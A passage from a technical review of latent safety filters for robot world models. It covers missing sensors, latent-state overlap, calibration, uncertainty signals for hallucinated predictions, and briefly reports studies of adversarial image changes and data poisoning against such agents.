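To create a prediction gap, the experiment had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. A spill becomes visible only when it's too late to prevent. The experiment used a different world model, with a pretrained image encoder, and a simpler safety check that predicts a short series of actions and compares the highest predicted failure probability with a threshold. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no intervention, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused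 one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

### Measuring what the sensors reveal

Kim and colleagues measure estimation gaps with mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y without the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains with it. H(Y | X) can't be computed exactly, so the prediction loss of a simple linear classifier trained on the encoder's output is used instead. This loss is at least as large as H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information the observation provides about Y. Dividing that bound by H(Y) gives a score that is 0 if the observation provides no information and 1 if it fully determines Y.

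| Observation | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.80 | 97% | 98% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 84% | 69% |

If 10% of images are unsafe, a classifier that labels every image safe is 90% accurate, but its labels give no information about which images are unsafe. This is why accuracy makes the colour camera look adequate for the wax. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, also reveals the problem.

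The score covers one observation at a time, so it leaves out anything the latent state stores from earlier observations, such as how long the pan has been on the hotplate. It also can't detect a prediction gap, since the colour camera scores 0.96 for the rice.

To measure prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues compare predicted and actual safety labels over 16-step rollouts. In the wax task, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one example, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating. Training on such predictions gives a fallback policy little incentive to lift the pan.

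The models' overall results for the rice were almost identical, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 0.988 and 0.991. In the few cases where the models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times out of four. An average over all recordings can therefore hide an important difference.

### Two partial repairs

In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. With the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without needing an infrared camera at run time.

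This training could not add temperature information to the colour images. The third model's information score was 0.15, no better than before. Its predictions of what happens next did improve, probably because lifting the pan cools it whatever its current temperature. The filter therefore learned how to intervene but not when. On a brightness scale where failure begins at 0.75, it intervened at 0.52 ± 0.21, compared with 0.70 ± 0.07 for the filter with an infrared camera.

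Kim and colleagues also trained the failed colour-only filter's encoder on safety labels, by passing the failure classifier's loss back through the whole world model. This joint training did not make up for the missing sensor. Reconstructing a whole infrared image helped much more than predicting one safe-or-unsafe label per image, although the experiment doesn't show whether reconstruction improved the latent states or the dynamics model.

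For the rice, they kept the world models and changed the threshold using conformal calibration. They recorded 50 real spills, noted the highest failure probability the model had predicted before each one, and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of these. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, the chance that its highest predicted probability falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or about 12%. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

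| Robot completed the pour | Full bottle (should stop) | Empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Calibration made the two systems about equally safe, but the colour-only system achieved this by stopping almost every pour, full or empty.

### Safe and dangerous states in the same place

The wax and rice experiments lacked a sensor, but an encoder can also discard safety information that the sensors did record. If the encoder maps a safe state and a dangerous state to the same latent state, a filter that reads only the latent state must treat them alike. To block an action in the dangerous state, it must also block that action in the safe state, where it would do no harm.

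*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much conservatism an encoder makes unavoidable for a safety filter. It sorts recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions, and defines the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

Suppose 100 safe pushes and 20 dangerous ones fall into three cells. The first contains 50 safe pushes, the second 30 safe and 1 dangerous, and the third 20 safe and 19 dangerous. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block the second and third cells to block every dangerous push. This also blocks 50 of the 100 safe pushes, so the overlap is 50%. The general proof uses the same count to show that no filter of this kind can block every dangerous push in the recorded data while blocking fewer safe ones.

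The measure is strict, because a single dangerous push rules out 30 safe ones in the second cell. It also depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, so comparisons between encoders make sense only when they use the same number of cells.

### Three places for the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of training a filter on safety labels. The first trains a classifier on the latent states of a frozen world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's own loss, as SafeDreamer does with costs. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels alone.

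Mootz and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block was placed somewhere in the maze. The camera images showed the block, but the measurements included only the ball's position and speed. If the filter rejected an action, the ball braked. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, then ran the same planner with each.

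| | Frozen world model | Labels in the world-model loss | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted when only the block made them dangerous | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions blocked | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
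| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder therefore removed most collisions without reducing success, although it allowed more wall contacts than the other two. The 2% guarantee doesn't strictly cover these runs, because the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's.

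Such guarantees can hide a high error rate for one type of danger. In the third row of the table, the filter on the frozen world model met its target of accepting at most 2% of dangerous actions overall, but it accepted 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most dangerous actions involved only walls, which the filter could infer from the ball's position.

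Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the frozen world model was right about both scenes in 0% of the pairs. Adding labels to the world-model loss raised this to 10%, and the separate encoder reached 86%.

Joint training did little here, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label placement. The separate encoder was a convolutional network that also learned to predict braking time, while the other two designs used a transformer. Mootz and colleagues ran joint training only once, with a weight of one on the label loss. Ma and colleagues had found that Dreamer's reward loss could need a weight of 100 to affect the latent state enough, and a label loss may need a similar increase.

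The world model also had no decoder. It learned by predicting the next latent state and the action between two states, and neither task requires much information about a block that the ball seldom touches. Dreamer's reconstruction loss would probably have kept the block in the latent state, because the block fills a whole section of the maze and many pixels of the image.

*Latent Safety Filters* (2026), an earlier study with the same first author, compared 30 pairs of encoders for controlling a cart on a track. Adding a loss for predicting safety cut the estimated difference in safety between states that share a latent state by more than a factor of ten, without making the encoders worse at imitating a policy. The error of the latent dynamics model did not show which encoders mapped states that differ in safety to the same latent state, so accurate latent predictions are not evidence that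 a filter has the information it needs.

A world model can also be trained on safety labels in a second stage. *DreamGuard* (2026) trains an RSSM first on recorded trajectories and then on risk labels, and uses it to check language-model agents' actions before the actions are executed.

Adding safety labels to the world-model loss makes the encoder more likely to keep safety information, but doesn't ensure that it will. The other losses compete for the same latent state, and training can't recover information that no sensor records. A separate encoder avoids the competition, and engineers can retrain it without changing the planner.

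However, the separate encoder's task in the maze was easier than that of a filter for the wax. It evaluated one action at a time, followed by braking, and braking reliably stopped the ball. When a pan is on a hotplate, stopping causes the failure. The filter has to predict that lifting will cool the pan, so the safety information must be in a latent state that a dynamics model can predict. A separate encoder would then need its own dynamics model, which would have its own errors.

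## Unfamiliar inputs: hallucinated futures and unreliable uncertainty

A latent safety filter can block a dangerous action only if its world model predicts the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (Seo and colleagues, May 2025) gives a simple example of a model that fails to do this. A simulated car drives at constant speed and must steer around two forbidden regions. The training recordings never showed the car entering one of these regions. When the world model imagined the car driving into that region, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction would not intervene.

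Researchers call a prediction a hallucination when it looks plausible but doesn't match what would really happen. A Dreamer model learns to produce latent states like those in its recordings, often even when the situation is new. The predicted state then looks normal, so any warning sign has to come from the step that led to it. Seo and colleagues tested this on a task where the car had never failed in training. Balanced accuracy was 78% for a filter that judged only how common the predicted latent state was, and 93% for one that judged the combination of state and action.

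### Disagreement as a sign of missing data

Seo and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of data, as a danger in itself. They estimate it with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Plentiful recordings push the networks towards the same answer, but their answers differ where recordings are scarce because the data constrain them less.

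The ensemble consists of five or ten small networks trained alongside a frozen Dreamer world model. Given a latent state and an action, network k predicts a Gaussian distribution p_k over the next latent state. The disagreement between K networks is

u = H( (1/K) Σ_k p_k ) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)

where H(p) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx is a form of entropy. The first term measures the total uncertainty, and the second measures the randomness that the networks expect on average. Subtracting it leaves the part that comes from their differences.

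Suppose one network predicts that a push will move the cup 10 cm and another predicts 14 cm. If each gives a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each gives a standard deviation of 10 cm, u is only 0.02, because noise could easily account for a difference of 4 cm. A simpler measure, the variance of the two mean predictions, is the same in both cases.

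The filter then replaces the failure classifier's output ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε a threshold. Any step with a disagreement above ε now counts as a failure. Seo and colleagues set ε using recordings they had kept out of training. For the car, they chose it so that in about 95% of ordinary trajectories, at least 95% of the steps stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it guarantees nothing about how many unfamiliar dangers the filter will catch.

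In a second car task, the recordings were 50 random trajectories and 1,000 expert ones that stayed well clear of an obstacle. Adding the uncertainty term cut the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 30% to 5%. When the car started out heading for the obstacle, the term raised the share of safe trajectories from 63% to 82%. With 500 random trajectories instead of 50, both filters reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, so the uncertainty term mattered only when data were scarce.

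A harder simulated task required a robot arm to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| | No filter | Filter without uncertainty | Filter with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without failure | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Failure | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Actions overridden | 0% | 7% | 38% |

The extra safety required far more interventions. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action sequences that had made a real Jenga tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter, but in only 8% with the uncertainty-aware one.

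The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe situation. If even the fallback action leads to high disagreement, the filter has no action it can rely on to keep the robot safe, so the robot stops and waits for a person. Stopping works for a Jenga tower, but it would be the wrong response for the pan of wax on its hotplate.

### When the uncertainty fades but the error doesn't

Ensembles have worked well in models that predict measured positions and speeds directly. When such a model reaches unfamiliar states, its predictions usually become erratic and the disagreement between ensemble members stays high. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether this also holds for Dreamer's RSSM.

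The experiments used four simulated control tasks, one in which a cart swings up a pole and three in which different robots run or hop. Each task had five training runs with Gaussian latent states and five with categorical ones. Five additional networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate.

Latent states have no physical units, so to measure the error, Berger and colleagues trained a decoder to turn each state into body positions. Adding the decoder hardly affected the agents' performance. They then generated imagined rollouts of 50 steps, carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions. Some rollouts began in the states with the lowest disagreement and others in those with the highest.

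Position errors grew during the rollouts in both groups. In rollouts from familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low throughout. In rollouts from unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the predictions were getting worse.

Some of this fall may come from how Berger and colleagues chose the starting states. They picked those with the most extreme disagreement, so disagreement would probably drop in the following steps anyway. But this choice can't explain why disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states as the error grew.

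Berger and colleagues attribute the result to an attractor effect, in which the RSSM pulls imagined rollouts towards latent states that are common in the training data. In their two-dimensional plots of the latent states, a rollout from an unfamiliar state soon joined the paths of ordinary rollouts. A comparable rollout in a model that used positions and speeds became unstable instead. They describe these plots as observations, not firm proof.

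Disagreement among the ensemble's networks measures how reliable the next step is given the imagined state, so it can miss an error already in that state. Suppose the robot pushes the cup harder than in any of its recordings, and a real cup would fall over. The networks may disagree about this first step. But if the model then imagines the cup standing upright, the next step starts from a familiar state, and all the networks correctly predict that an upright cup stays upright. Disagreement falls almost to zero, even though the real cup is lying on its side.

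This effect also raised predicted rewards, which were consistently higher in imagined rollouts than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. Predictions were accurate when an observation corrected them at every step. After training, many familiar states come from a competent policy, so a rollout that drifts towards them also drifts towards high rewards. This explanation fits tasks with frequent rewards better than AntMaze, where the agent had almost no successes for rollouts to drift towards.

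The findings don't rule out Seo and colleagues' filter. Its safety value depends on the worst step of a rollout, so a single spike in disagreement is enough to trigger it, even if the disagreement later fades. A series of small errors that each stay below the threshold is harder to catch. The filter's imagined rollouts were also shorter, at most 20 or 30 steps compared with Berger and colleagues' 50. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the RSSM learns its latent dynamics. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not solve it.

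### Signals that wait for an observation

Other warning signals measure different things, and some become available only after the robot has acted.

| Signal | What it measures | Needs the next observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several networks differ about the next latent state | No |
| Surprise | How far the encoder's distribution is from the predicted one | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal set | How large recent errors in predicted latent states have been | Yes |
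| Learned doubt | How much training evidence supports a predicted step | No |
| Dreamer 4-style signals | How stable a prediction is when the model decodes or repeats it | No |

A signal that needs an observation can't stop the actor, or a filter's fallback policy, from learning from a hallucinated rollout. It also comes too late if the model's first wrong prediction is about an irreversible accident. Its advantage is that it checks the model against real observations.

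In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) used surprise, the divergence KL(q ‖ p) between DreamerV3's encoder output and its prediction, to detect faulty sensors. In simulated driving and robot navigation, surprise rose as they added more noise to the images. Their agent looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. During training, they randomly hid sensors so the agent could learn to manage without them.

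This agent generally outperformed the alternatives with up to five failed sensors in the driving simulator, though at least one sensor always worked. Delayed images were harder to handle than glare, and performance fell steadily as the delay grew. For agents with only one camera, Zollicoffer and colleagues rejected images with unusually large reconstruction errors, and the agents relied on their own predictions until a usable image arrived.

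An agent can't distinguish a faulty camera from an unexpected event by surprise alone. If the model predicts an upright cup and the cup tips over, images from a working camera will also be surprising. An agent that prefers the least surprising sensor could then ignore the one that shows the spill. The method is therefore better suited to sensor faults than to hallucinations.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) instead keeps the observation and uses the prediction error to make a safety filter more cautious. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes. It uses recent distances to set a radius around its next prediction, searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value, and bases its decision on that state.

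The radius adapts during the run. Cao and Bansal aim for about 20% of errors to exceed it, so the filter starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. An error outside the radius moves it from there to the 84th percentile, and an error inside moves it down by one percentage point. An upper limit set from earlier recordings keeps the search from reaching latent states that make no physical sense.

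They tested the filter with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. Seo and colleagues' ensemble score barely changed, and their filter let the car crash. All the networks in the ensemble had learned the old speed from the same recordings, so they made the same wrong prediction. An ensemble can reveal missing data, but it can't detect that the world has changed since the recordings.

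Cao and Bansal tested filters in a simulated task with a robot arm and a fragile vase, changing the model's time step or delaying its observations. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and left the arm stuck. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks safely.

Cao and Bansal also made 480 runs with a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded actions under four filters. Their filter and the best competing one both prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. When observations were delayed, the competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. Because the actions were replays, these runs couldn't show whether a filter would leave the robot stuck.

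The experiments support the method better than its mathematical guarantee does. With the settings for the real arm, the theorem guarantees that in at least 75% of trajectories, the share of errors outside the radius is at most 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, this limit is 62%. The guarantee also requires new trajectories to resemble the earlier recordings, which is doubtful once the filter starts to intervene.

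### Doubt during imagination

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, train the dynamics model to report how much experience supports each prediction. Their method works with categorical latent states like those of DreamerV3. For each categorical variable, the model outputs an amount of evidence for every class. If S is the total evidence, the doubt is

u = 2 / (2 + S)

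A share 1 − u of the model's prediction then follows the evidence, and the remaining share u is spread evenly over all the classes. DreamerV3 always spreads 1% evenly, which is equivalent to assigning the same evidence, 198, to every step, including ones it has never experienced. In Wen and colleagues' version, a step with evidence of 2 has a doubt of 50%.

The ordinary loss determines which classes get the evidence but barely constrains the total, so an added loss pushes all evidence towards zero. Some evidence remains on the recorded steps because predicting them accurately requires it, but elsewhere it should disappear.

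The agent converts its doubt about each step into a trust value and multiplies these values over successive steps. Five steps with a doubt of 10% each leave a trust of 0.62, and later familiar steps can't raise it. This would help with the drift in *Biased Dreams*, provided doubt rises at the first wrong step. When trust is low, the λ-return puts less weight on the imagined future and more on the critic. But Wen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pattern of doubt, the critic still converges to the policy's value in the learned model, so a persistent error in the model can still reach the critic.

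They compared doubt with 17 other signals across four world models. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze, revealing a new room with familiar wall textures. The score for this test is the chance that a signal is higher for an image of the new room than for a familiar image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In another test, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and measured how much each signal rose. The table gives the results for DreamerV3, averaged over five runs.

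| Signal | Recognising the new room | Rise with random actions (running cheetah) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned doubt | 0.77 | 2.33 times |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.31 | 1.14 times |
| Surprise | 0.24 | – |
| Ensemble predicting latent states | 0.33 | 1.04 times |
| Ensemble of whole world models | 0.21 | – |

Most of the other signals were lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze, so they wrongly indicated that the new room was more familiar. Surprise had worked for Zollicoffer and colleagues because noise changes the pixels, but a new room made of familiar walls apparently produces little surprise.

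The random-action test shows that uncertainty can serve as a warning during imagination, before any observation arrives. But this test is easier than the case in *Biased Dreams*, because every random action can take the rollout further from experience. *Biased Dreams* used the trained policy's actions, which may lead back to familiar states.

Doubt also triggered an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot, while entropy triggered none. In the maze, Wen and colleagues had the agent turn around whenever doubt stayed high for three frames. Of 145 such turns, 143 happened in rooms that had changed. In a single pair of runs, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362.

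Multiplying trust helps partly because it gives later steps less trust. When Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted 20% of imagined steps, the average prediction error fell, but discarding the latest steps instead worked about as well. When they compared only steps at the same depth, discarding the least trusted still reduced the error by up to 23%. Trust therefore gives some information beyond a step's depth, which is all that a shorter rollout length takes into account.

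### Which part of the model hallucinates

Hansen and Wang traced hallucinations to different parts of their Dreamer 4-style model. The encoder and decoder can misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. For example, they may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the agent in the right place but with the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model can predict the same plausible future whatever the agent does. Over several steps, a rollout can also include impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

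For each problem, they proposed a signal that needs neither a new observation nor extra training. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts while the model removes noise from it. The third is the spread among repeated predictions that start from different random noise. They divided all three by the usual amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes raise them even when the predictions are good.

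On 9,000 unseen sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with the error of the predicted video was about 0.80 in magnitude. This is good evidence that the signals can indicate prediction errors during imagination on familiar tasks. They are less useful for identifying which part has failed, because all three follow the same overall error. The third also can't fully separate ignorance from chance, since a cup that tips half the time would also produce a wide spread.

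Hansen and Wang argue that gaps in the data cause all of these failures. Sampling every task equally during training, instead of favouring those with the most frames, made the predicted videos more accurate and lowered all three signals. They also used the first signal to choose what to record on ten new tasks. With 50 recordings per task, the agent's planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 with recordings from experts or human players.

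Recordings of random actions had improved the predicted videos but gave a planning score of only 0.228, lower than with no new data. Each score comes from three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. Still, the result suggests that reducing hallucination in the situations a good policy will encounter is more useful than reducing it in general.

### Deliberate interference

Besides accidents such as faulty sensors and missing data, a deliberate attack could mislead a world model. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four Dreamer-family agents on 20 simulated tasks with small, deliberately chosen changes to the camera images. On the ten control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the agents kept roughly 30 to 40% of the maximum score, averaged over the strengths tested, compared with about 60 to 80% under random noise. Simple image clean-up recovered only part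 of the loss. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, found that altering a small share of the data used to update a world model could greatly reduce an agent's performance, and the defences they tried did not prevent this. They tested the planning agents TD-MPC2 and DINO-WM, so the size of the effect on Dreamer is unknown.
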